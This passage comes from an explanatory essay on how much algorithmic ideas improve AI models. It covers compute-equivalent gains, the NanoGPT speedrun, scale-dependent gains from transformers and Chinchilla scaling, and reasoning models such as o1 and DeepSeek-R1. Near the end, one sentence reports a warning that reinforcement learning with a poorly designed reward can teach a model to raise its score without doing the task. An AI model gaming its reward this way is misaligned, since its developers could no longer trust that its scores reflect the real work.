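Davidson and colleagues applied the measure to techniques for improving a finished model, such as better prompts, access to tools, or a short period of further training called fine-tuning. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute on at least one benchmark, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training.

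Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. On those tests, tool use was therefore worth more than a 20-fold increase in compute. It brought no significant improvement on translation, even though one of the tools was a translation system.

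InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions, is a more extreme case. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the fine-tuning improved instruction following by as much as using over 3,900 times more compute would have, but they found no gain on many other language tasks. At fivefold growth a year, compute takes about five years to increase that much. But a gain on one task is worth less than the same factor of compute, because a GPT-3 trained with that much more compute would have been better at almost everything, and InstructGPT wasn't.

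Some techniques also reduce the compute needed for training but increase the compute needed for each answer. Prompting Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM to write out a chain of thought improved its results on school mathematics more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. The gain was equivalent to about 9 times as much training compute, but each answer took up to ten times as much compute. Another technique has a model write 100 solutions and a second, fine-tuned model pick the best. On a mathematics test, this was worth more than 26 times as much training compute, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute. That trade is worthwhile for a hard problem that needs to be solved only once, but it may not be for a chatbot with millions of users.

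Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and often had only two models to compare, so many of their figures are lower limits. They have little confidence in any single figure, and they found smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting with newer models. Still, their survey shows that a cheap addition can improve performance on some tasks more than a year's growth in compute would.

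### The NanoGPT speedrun

Most companies keep their improvements secret, but one public contest has documented every step. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on text it hasn't seen, as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The training text stays the same, but contestants can change almost everything else. They started in May 2024 from Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and took 45 minutes to train.

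By April 2026 there had been 82 records, including the starting point, and METR (2026) reports a 33-fold speedup. If the 81 improvements had all been the same size, each would have made training about 4% faster, but their sizes varied widely. The table shows the five largest, calculated from the times listed in *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024) by Keller Jordan, the contest's founder.

| Record | Main change | Minutes before and after | Speedup |
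|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | New activation function, different starting values and two other changes | 22.3 → 15.2 | 1.47 times |
| 2 | Better learning rate and a newer way to encode word positions | 45 → 31.4 | 1.43 times |
| 12 | FlexAttention, a software tool that made much longer inputs practical | 7.2 → 5.03 | 1.43 times |
| 9 | Connections that skip layers, and two other changes | 10.8 → 8.2 | 1.32 times |
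| 3 | Muon, a new optimizer | 31.4 → 24.9 | 1.26 times |

Together these five records made training five times faster, which is nearly half of all the progress on a logarithmic scale. The average improvement was 4%, but the early ones were much larger. The first 18, up to January 2025, made training 14 times faster, averaging about 16% each. The other 63 made it another 2.3 times faster, averaging 1.3% each, and none of them cut the time by more than 8%.

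Three of the five records combine several ideas, so each of those ideas sped up training by less than the table suggests. Muon sped it up by more, because two later records refined it. Muon is an optimizer, the procedure for changing a model's parameters after each batch of examples. With its refinements, it made training about 1.6 times faster. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, later adopted it.

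Much of the early speedup came from catching up with existing methods. METR (2026) classified the ideas behind the first 77 records, which together gave a 31-fold speedup, by their origin. Ideas that contestants imported unchanged from papers or software contributed a factor of 6.7, ideas they adapted contributed 3.0, and ideas they invented contributed 1.6. As in image recognition after AlexNet, the easy improvements came first. METR also rated how obvious each idea was, and those it rated shallow or moderate accounted for a factor of about 21.

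Progress was steadier per hour of work than per month. The record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell by about 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. But METR estimates that after record 19 each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, with no clear increase even as the training time halved. Christiano would expect this, since he attributed the jump in computer Go to a jump in investment. The evidence is thin, though, because METR interviewed two contributors and otherwise had an AI model guess the hours from the code. For one record, the AI model guessed about 7 hours, but the contributor remembered 40.

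The contest measures time, so a faster record doesn't necessarily use less compute. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach estimates that nearly all of the speedup came from doing fewer operations, and that everything else contributed only a factor of 1.1. That factor seems low, since a single software upgrade made training 9% faster. But the order of magnitude is probably right, because training tokens alone fell from 10 billion to 0.73 billion in the first eight months.

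The speedrun also makes research look more productive than it is, because the list leaves out failed attempts. Contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. Some tricks also help only at this model size, so the 33-fold gain wouldn't carry over in full to a large model.

### What would count as modest?

The claim that modest increases in scale can match new ideas can't be tested until its defenders put a number on "modest". Otherwise, they could call a factor of 2 modest today and a factor of 50 modest after the next surprise. They also have to specify how much compute they will measure the gain at, since some ideas are worth more in larger models, and which test they will use, since Toolformer's gain was above 20 on some tasks but only 1 on translation.

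An idea can reasonably be called modest if it is worth less than a fivefold increase in compute, measured on a broad test and at the scale of the largest training runs of its time. Leading developers currently increase their compute fivefold in a year, so missing such an idea would set the field back by less than a year. The table converts some of the gains into months at today's growth rate. Most of the measurements used smaller models or narrower tests than this definition requires, so they are only a guide.

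| Idea | Compute-equivalent gain | Months of compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| Average speedrun record | 1.04 | 0.3 |
| Muon, with its refinements | 1.6 | 4 |
| Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data | 2 to 4 | 5 to 10 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, on school mathematics | 9 | 16 |
| All the speedrun records together | 33 | 26 |
| Transformer instead of LSTM | About 60 | 31 |

Ho and colleagues estimated the figures for Chinchilla and the transformer. Every speedrun record is modest by this definition, and so are nearly all the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested. The transformer isn't, because by these figures it was worth more than two years of the speedrun's combined improvements. So the claim holds for the typical idea but not for at least one very important one. A forecaster who expects the next idea to be typical will usually be correct but could occasionally be wrong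 by years.

Christiano could reply that the transformer dates from 2017, when far fewer people worked on language models, and that a crowded field has fewer ideas that big left to find. The speedrun supports this a little, since its improvements got smaller as the contest went on. But contestants must reach a fixed loss with a fixed dataset and a model of about the same size. Those rules favour refinements of the existing design, so the contest would probably miss a new idea as big as the transformer.

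A large gain also doesn't mean that anyone could have bought enough chips to get the same result without the idea. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute for GPT-4 cost about $50 million. If its developers had lacked an idea worth a factor of 60, they would have needed about $3 billion of compute to make up for it. A few companies could pay that now, but no laboratory was spending close to that much on a single training run in 2022.

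It also assumes that the old method would still work at the larger scale. Patel and Han argue that many new designs mattered mainly because they made large training runs possible. Without them, the adjustments to the parameters can grow out of control or the chips can run out of memory. Their version of GPT-3's recipe became unstable on one of the datasets, even at a small scale. An experiment on small models captures little of the value of these improvements. FlashAttention, a widely used program that moves data around a chip more efficiently, leaves the number of operations unchanged, so its compute-equivalent gain is 1 by definition.

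The compute-equivalent gain of some additions can't be calculated. Davidson and colleagues describe a system in which several copies of GPT-4 search the web, read lab equipment manuals and write code to control a liquid-handling robot, which lets the system carry out chemical syntheses from a one-line request. They give no figure for systems like this because a language model alone can't do the task, and no amount of extra pretraining would connect it to the robot.

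## Do some ideas pay off only at large scale?

The gains from some ideas grow with compute, so a method that looks useless in a small experiment can help a lot in a training run a million times larger. Researchers often treat an idea's compute-equivalent gain as fixed, however, and assume that a method that halves the compute a small model needs will do the same for a large one. Two ideas whose gains grow this way may account for most of the measured improvement in pretraining methods between 2017 and 2023.

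### How a small difference in slope adds up

Suppose that loss falls as a power of compute with both an old method and a new one, but slightly faster with the new one, so that exponent b is larger than exponent a:

- old method: L = A × C^−a
- new method: L = B × C^−b

If a developer trains a model with the new method and compute C, the old method needs some other amount, C′, to reach the same loss:

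A × C′^−a = B × C^−b

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

C′ ÷ C = (A ÷ B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. Otherwise, the gain is proportional to compute raised to the power b/a − 1. If both methods have the same loss floor, the formula applies to the loss above that floor.

If the two methods have exponents of 0.045 and 0.05 and perform equally well at 10^18 FLOP, the power is 0.05 ÷ 0.045 − 1, or about 0.111. At 10^25 FLOP, ten million times more compute, the gain is (10^7)^0.111, or about 6.

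| Compute (FLOP) | New method's loss, compared with the old | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.3% higher | 0.6 |
| 10^18 | Equal | 1 |
| 10^20 | 2.3% lower | 1.7 |
| 10^22 | 4.5% lower | 2.8 |
| 10^25 | 7.7% lower | 6 |

A lab that compared the two methods at 10^16 FLOP would reject the new one, because the old one does as well with 40% less compute. But at 10^25 FLOP, the new method improves results by more than a year's growth in compute would.

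*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes an informal version of this argument. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation work best in the end, by a large margin. Researchers usually work as if their compute were fixed, which makes building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more compute becomes available. In terms of the formula, built-in knowledge makes a method better at first but gives it a smaller exponent. The hand-designed image features that AlexNet beat fit this description.

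Sutton's lesson is less helpful for choosing between two general methods. It doesn't favour either the transformer or the LSTM, the network the transformer replaced, because both learn language from text without built-in grammar, even though their scaling exponents seem to be quite different.

### Comparing LSTMs with transformers

Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues looked for the ideas responsible, their own experiments accounted for less than a factor of 10, and other published measurements added less than another factor of 10.

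Their tests of single components, on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, gave these gains:

- 1.87 from moving normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, from after each layer's main calculation to before it
- 1.67 from a newer optimizer, AdamW
- 1.44 from a newer way of encoding word positions
- 1.17 from a newer activation function
- less than 1.05 from any change in how the learning rate falls during training

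The team then tested whether the gains depended on scale. They trained a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer with four older components, and a standard LSTM, each at a range of sizes from 1.6 million parameters up to 20–30 million. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and must store anything it might need later in a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer can look back at any earlier token directly.

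After subtracting an assumed floor of 1.9, they found exponents of 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. These exponents imply that every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the modern transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and about 26 times as much to reach 4.4.

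Gundlach and colleagues think the two transformers scale almost identically, which suggests that the newer components give about the same gain at every scale. But the two scaling exponents differ slightly, and if that difference is real, the modern transformer's advantage would nearly double as compute grows a millionfold.

Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data is the other scale-dependent idea. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most extra compute into larger models, a mistake that causes more inefficiency as compute grows. Gundlach's team calculated this inefficiency from the Chinchilla formula instead of training models. They used Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues have since corrected. The table shows their method's results with each set of constants.

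| Compute (FLOP) | Gain with the original constants | Gain with the corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 10^26 | 130 | 39 |

Nobody could have noticed at 10^19 FLOP that Kaplan's advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data was wrong. Following it at 10^26 FLOP would mean training a model with 34 trillion parameters on only about 480 billion tokens.

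### How much of the result is extrapolated?

In the current version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold by 2023. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, the new balance of parameters and data a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes, which are scale-dependent, make up 88% of the total.

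The team observed only a small part of this directly. Their largest training runs used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, and they assumed that a leading model of 2023 used about 10^22, more than 50,000 times as much. The factor of 352 comes from extending the fitted lines across that gap. The remaining factor of 2.6 includes an assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many subnetworks for each token. The team took that assumption from other papers.

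Small changes in the fit therefore change the total a lot. If the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the losses at 10^16 FLOP unchanged, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The paper's first version, from November 2025, gave a total of 6,930 for the same period, twice the current figure. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in all these cases, so that conclusion is much firmer than any of the totals.

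The LSTM's exponent is the weakest part of the evidence. The transformer's exponent is close to what another group found, but few researchers have studied how LSTMs scale, and Gundlach's team acknowledges that more thorough tuning might improve their LSTMs. They cite one independent study, on speech recognition, in which transformers also had the larger exponent.

The comparison also covers only LSTMs of the kind available before 2018. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested a modern descendant, xLSTM, against transformers similar to Meta's Llama 2. They trained 672 models with between 2.8 × 10^18 and 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same compute throughout that range. A transformer compares every token with every earlier one, so the compute needed for this step grows with the square of the text's length. The compute for xLSTM's equivalent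 step grows only in proportion to the length, which leaves more for a larger network.

Several of these researchers work for NXAI, the company behind xLSTM, and they didn't compare it with mixture-of-experts transformers. But if their result holds, the factor of 352 is the transformer's advantage over one old design. It doesn't show how far behind the field would be if nobody had invented the transformer, because researchers might have improved the LSTM instead. That would have required other new ideas, though, and xLSTM borrows part of its structure from the transformer.

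### Smooth progress from very few ideas

These results partly support both Christiano and Yudkowsky. In the first version of Gundlach's paper, the efficiency of leading models relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year even if nobody invents anything after the transformer, because the transformer's advantage grows as developers use more compute. The same models show no improvement in method when measured against an ordinary transformer. A steady annual rate of algorithmic progress can therefore come from one idea and growing compute, without a steady supply of new ideas.

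Using the first version's figures, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have improved only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and most of that slower progress would have come from the transformer.

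People who expect smooth progress can point out that the trend held for years and was driven by compute, which is easy to track. Someone who knew the transformer's exponent in 2018 could have predicted much of what followed, but no forecaster could have known it in 2016. If the fitted exponents are right, a field that kept using LSTMs would have been about three and a half years behind by 2023, at today's fivefold annual growth in compute, and would have fallen nearly five months further behind each year. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a few ideas can matter far more than the rest.

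But ideas that pay off only at large scale become harder to overlook as compute grows. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had found the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built transformer might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one, and researchers could hardly fail to notice. So they probably wouldn't overlook such an idea for decades, although this doesn't help anyone predict what it will be.

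More recent ideas may also depend on scale. Forethought cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models in which the gain keeps growing with compute, whereas Gundlach's team assumed a constant factor of 2. One study estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at only 10^20, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### Can small experiments pick the best method?

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained more than 100 models of ten designs, ranging from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The ordinary transformer improved fastest with scale, although it wasn't always the best at a given size. The table shows the losses of three designs. An automated search produced the Evolved Transformer, and the Performer approximates the transformer's look-back step with less computation.

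| Model size | Transformer | Evolved Transformer | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.88 |
| Small | 2.02 | 2.04 | 2.44 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.79 | 2.23 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.62 | 2.16 |
| Largest | 1.49 | 1.55 | Not reported |

A laboratory that tested only the tiny models would have narrowly preferred the Evolved Transformer to the ordinary Transformer and ended up with a worse large model. It would have rejected the Performer at any size. In this comparison, small tests were enough to rule out a poor design but not to choose between two good ones.

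Tay and colleagues warn against committing to an expensive training run with a design that drastically changes the look-back step, and they suggest that this risk may explain why most leading models of the time stayed close to the original transformer. The caution is sensible for each developer, but it could leave a design with a better exponent untested at the scale where its advantage would show. Beck and colleagues found that xLSTM scaled well even though, like the Performer, it avoids computation that grows with the square of the text's length, so the whole approach shouldn't be judged by one early example.

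Small tests are unreliable partly because of poor tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, the researchers varied how many settings they tried for hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which developers choose before training. With 4 settings for each model size, they saw no scaling law. With 16 they still couldn't estimate one reliably, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Only 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss for models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million. So although small models take less compute to train, they are harder to tune, and a researcher who tries only a few settings may mistake a lucky choice of settings for a better method.

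This is a reason to be careful with Gundlach's exponents. The team tried eight learning rates for each model size but kept most other settings fixed.

*Small-Scale Experiments* also tested its advice on an old dispute, whether normalisation should come before or after each layer's main calculation. The field took nearly three years to settle on "before". The paper reached the same answer with models of up to 134 million parameters, using about as much compute as a handful of runs with a billion. But when the researchers extended the curves to much larger models, the result depended on the floor they assumed for each curve. "Before" stayed ahead if both designs had the same floor, but "after" eventually overtook it if each had its own. The small models couldn't show which assumption was right, so the researchers chose "before" based on the range they had tested and how much easier it was to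 tune.

Improvements in data can pay off less at large scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper Forethought cites, reports that removing low-quality text helps when compute is small, but that with enough compute it is best to remove nothing. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* offers an explanation. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so it benefits from careful selection, while a large one has capacity for lower-quality text and would otherwise have to be trained on the same good text many times. This is why Patel and Han suspect that their 12-fold gain from better data would be smaller in large models.

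### How much compute did the ideas take to find?

An idea that helps at large scale may still take little compute to discover. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, wanted to know whether limits on compute would slow the discovery of better methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), he catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. For each innovation, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and, where possible, recorded the speed of the hardware.

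| Innovation | Year | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 |
| Chinchilla's scaling laws | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.85 × 10^23 |

The transformer's inventors used a single machine with eight GPUs. Chinchilla's scaling laws took about 2,600 times as much compute, which makes sense if the fault they corrected hardly shows below 10^20 FLOP. The transformer's advantage was already visible in small models. Forethought, again using the first version's fits, estimates that it was about 91-fold at the scale where the transformer first appeared. But small experiments alone couldn't establish that the advantage would keep growing over the next several orders of magnitude.

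Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible under strict limits on total compute and hardware speed. About half needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half could have run on hardware no faster than eight H100 GPUs. By Barnett's figures, only 13 or 14 would have met both limits. For example, nine innovations needed almost no compute in total, but most of those were ways of dividing work among many chips, which researchers have to test on many chips.

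These counts leave out failed experiments, the earlier research behind each idea, and later work to check that it held up in larger models. They also cover only innovations that the developers of open models chose to disclose. On the other hand, researchers with limited compute would probably use it more carefully. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow the discovery of new methods dramatically.

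That may become less true. Among innovations that needed more than a trivial amount of compute, the compute used to develop each one grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical such innovation in 2028 will need around 10^24 FLOP, roughly 500 times what it took to train GPT-2.

Barnett counts each innovation once, regardless of its value. Both limits would have allowed the transformer to be developed, but developers would have gained much less from it under a permanent cap on training runs. Forethought therefore argues that a cap would hold back capabilities more than the usual estimates of algorithmic progress imply. If training runs keep growing, Forethought expects attempts to restrict research into better methods to be less effective, because the most valuable ideas will become easier to find.

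## Were reasoning models foreseeable?

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The main ingredients had been public for more than two years, and some of OpenAI's researchers had been confident since mid-2023 that the approach would work. But the press ran many headlines that autumn about AI progress slowing down. Reasoning models brought a much larger gain than the typical new idea, so they are an important test of the claim that missing an idea delays the field by only a few months.

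### How a reasoning model learns

A developer starts with a pretrained model and a large collection of problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programs that must pass a set of tests. Training then repeats a loop:

1. The model writes many attempts at the same problem, each consisting of a chain of thought and an answer.
2. A program marks each answer right or wrong.
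3. The training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the right attempts become more likely and the wrong ones less likely.
4. The adjusted model tries the next batch of problems.

The essay *The sample efficiency black hole* says that training can involve hundreds or thousands of attempts per problem. It describes this as manufacturing data, because the developer uses compute to find good solutions and then trains the model to predict them, much as the model learned to predict text from the internet.

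GRPO, the procedure that the Chinese company DeepSeek used, compares each attempt at a problem with the model's other attempts at it. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts and gets 4 right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt then has a weight of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The weight applies to the whole chain of thought, so nobody has to judge which steps were good. Over many problems, training strengthens habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a result, more than it weakens them.

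If all 16 attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in 16, while one that solves it once in ten has an 81% chance. The method therefore works only on a model that already succeeds sometimes. In the essay that published OpenAI's losses, Jakub Pachocki recalls that GPT-4's skill at using a chain of thought motivated the company to train for it. The same training would have produced little with a much weaker model.

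DeepSeek first applied the loop directly to its pretrained model, V3, producing R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero reasoned well, but its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek began by training V3 on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then ran the loop with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Next, it had the model write many answers and trained it on the good ones, along with material that involved no reasoning. This training also improved the model's writing. A final RL stage made the model more helpful and less harmful while refining its reasoning.

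A trained model can use more compute on a hard question by writing a longer chain of thought. A developer can also run the model on the same question many times and take the most common answer. Both methods add to the cost of each question, whereas the developer pays for pretraining only once.

### The first results

OpenAI (in its September 2024 announcement) and DeepSeek (in its January 2025 paper) reported results on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number.

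| Model | Right on one attempt | Right by majority vote of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | Not listed |
| o1 | 74% | 83% |
| R1-Zero, before RL | 15.6% | Not listed |
| R1-Zero, after RL | 71.0% | 86.7% |
| R1 | 79.8% | Not listed |

o1 reached 93% when OpenAI generated 1,000 solutions to each problem and used a learned scoring function to choose among them. The public could use only a preview in September, and the full o1 followed in December.

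R1-Zero gives the cleaner comparison because it is the same network before and after RL, whereas OpenAI compared two products and disclosed little about how their training differed. Both companies still reported gains of more than 55 percentage points with one attempt per problem. DeepSeek also published its method and released the model for download.

Mathematics contests suit this kind of training unusually well. METR's software tasks take more steps and involve more kinds of work. On those tasks, Lee puts o1's time horizon at 40 minutes and GPT-4's at 4 minutes.

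### What researchers knew beforehand

Researchers at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022. It cost almost nothing to try, and by 2023 it was standard practice.

The idea of training a model on its own successful reasoning is nearly as old. In March 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues described the Self-Taught Reasoner. Their model wrote out its reasoning for each question. They kept the attempts that ended in the right answer, trained the model on them and repeated the process. When the model failed, they told it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. On a test of common sense, their 6-billion-parameter model did about as well as a version of GPT-3 that was 30 times larger and trained directly on the answers.

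That is most of the recipe for o1. AlphaGo had also shown years earlier that a program could improve greatly by practising a task with a clear winner and loser. So by the middle of 2022, a well-informed researcher could have described a reasoning model and explained why it might work. But nobody had publicly shown that its performance would keep rising with far more RL. Zelikman's team used a small model and short explanations, and their gains levelled off after several rounds.

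OpenAI had better evidence that outsiders did not yet know about. Pachocki (2026) recalls in *An Alien Mind* that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow produced the first results that made the team confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models. Pachocki and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to absorb the idea that machines would become meaningfully smarter than people in their lifetime.

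This is a recollection from three years later, not a forecast recorded at the time and later scored. People also tend to remember the projects that succeeded. OpenAI must have had other promising projects in 2023 that failed, and without knowing how many, it is hard to judge how reliable this kind of confidence was. Still, the company later spent heavily on the approach, which suggests the confidence was real.

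### Who was surprised?

People at OpenAI had about 15 months' notice of reasoning models, but most outsiders had none, and the news they did get suggested that progress was stalling. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes headlines from autumn 2024 that declared scaling dead because larger pretraining runs no longer produced worthwhile gains. Those reports appeared around the time of o1 and were partly right about pretraining, but anyone who took them as a forecast for AI as a whole would have been badly wrong.

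Knowing the method didn't tell people how far it would go, either. After OpenAI presented o3, the successor to o1, in December 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that "basically no one is pricing in" how drastic progress would be. According to The Decoder's *AI progress in 2025 will be "even more dramatic," says Anthropic co-founder*, Anthropic hadn't yet released a reasoning model. Google had one, Gemini Flash Thinking. Clark had an interest in sounding optimistic about the industry, but he was right that claims that AI progress was stalling were premature.

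Competitors caught up quickly. DeepSeek published R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1, although OpenAI had kept most of its method secret. Once a laboratory knows that an approach works, it can commit staff and chips to it with much less risk. Because o1 showed competitors that the approach worked, it fits the definition of a prototype breakthrough. The Self-Taught Reasoner worked earlier but had little effect on most of the field, like the Swiss image-recognition networks before AlexNet.

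On METR's chart, o1 hardly looks like a surprise. The time horizon rose tenfold in the 21 months between GPT-4 and the full o1, doubling about every six months. It later doubled every four months, and by the end of 2025 GPT-5.2's horizon was about 90 times GPT-4's. A forecaster who extended the line would have done well without having heard of reasoning models, but nobody could have used the chart this way before o1 came out, because METR published it only in 2025. The chart also can't show whether the line would have continued if reasoning models had failed.

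### How much was the idea worth?

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) compares loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to show how much progress the loss does not capture. The figures appear in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家.

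| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 140 |

Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains, so the Claude losses can't be compared with OpenAI's. But within each family, scores rose a lot while loss barely changed. GPT-4.5, a large pretrained model that OpenAI released in February 2025 without the reasoning stage, had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

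GPT-4.5 offers a way to estimate how much pretraining would have had to improve to match the reasoning models. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. At that rate, loss would have had to fall by about 0.043 to match o1's gain of 15.5 points, and by about 0.062 to match o3's gain of 22 points. Cotra and Denain's fitted trend lines show OpenAI's loss falling by only 0.022 a year until early 2026. At that pace, pretraining alone would have taken about two years to match o1 and almost three to match o3.

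The same comparison gives a rough compute-equivalent gain. Transformer reports that each whole-numbered GPT model before GPT-5 was about 100 times larger than the last, so half a step suggests that GPT-4.5 used something like ten times GPT-4o's pretraining compute. If ten times the compute adds 10 points, then a 15.5-point gain is equivalent to using about 35 times the compute (10^1.55), and a 22-point gain to using about 160 times. These numbers are loose because OpenAI hasn't published the compute for either model. But o1's gain would be modest, meaning equivalent to less than a fivefold increase in compute, only if GPT-4.5 used less than 2.8 times as much compute as GPT-4o, which seems unlikely.

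This is strong evidence against the claim that every recent idea has helped only as much as a modest increase in scale would. Unlike the estimated advantage of the transformer over the LSTM, it doesn't depend on extrapolating from tiny models, and it comes from a time when the field already had many researchers and plenty of money. Christiano had expected surprises of this size to become rarer.

Christiano was closer on who would make the advance. It came from one of the best-funded laboratories, and rivals followed within months. No small team suddenly overtook several large ones, which is what would have troubled Christiano most. Yudkowsky was closer on the size of the gain. OpenAI also held something like one of Thiel's "secrets" for more than a year, but the secret then got out quickly and left the company with no lasting lead.

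### Problems with the comparison

The reasoning models used more compute to answer each question, and the calculations above don't include that extra compute. GPT-4o usually answers directly, while o1 may write thousands of tokens first. The Decoder reports that the most demanding version of o3 needed 170 times as much compute as the basic version, which already used more than o1. Part of the gain therefore came from shifting compute from training to answering questions.

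RL also used compute, but the amount can't be inferred from the losses or Kaplan's scores. The nearly equal losses suggest that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were built on the same pretrained model or very similar ones. Other things may still have changed between them, such as the post-training data. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits RL with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3, which leaves room for other causes.

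An October 2024 update nicknamed Claude 3.6 Sonnet gained 3 points without a separate reasoning mode. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model that could think at length before answering, gained another 7. Improvements after pretraining were thus already raising scores a little before reasoning arrived, and some of OpenAI's gain probably came from the same kind of routine work.

Anthropic's index also differs from the public one. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, but most of its hundreds of benchmarks are Anthropic's own, and few results connect the two sets. Its scores shouldn't be compared with Epoch's, and they may be less precise for other companies' models. Most benchmarks test tasks with checkable answers, which RL also improves most. An index built from work that is harder to check, such as advising a client or editing a novel, might show a smaller gap between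 o3 and GPT-4.5.

Finally, pretraining and reasoning training add to each other. GPT-4.5 was a large pretrained model that hadn't been trained to reason at length, so its score is weak evidence of how good a reasoning model OpenAI could have built from it. And if RL needs a model that sometimes succeeds, the benefit of reasoning training depends on scale. It would have done almost nothing for GPT-2, and its gains in 2024 depended on the billions that companies had already spent on pretraining.

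Despite these flaws, the comparison is useful for judging proposed limits on AI models. Pachocki proposed limits based partly on loss, but a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Kaplan warns that such a limit could also push developers to rely more on RL, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to raise its score without doing the task. Limits on training compute can also miss gains in capability. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, and many with much less, although they were far more capable than the models of 2024.

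### Why GPT-4.5 disappointed

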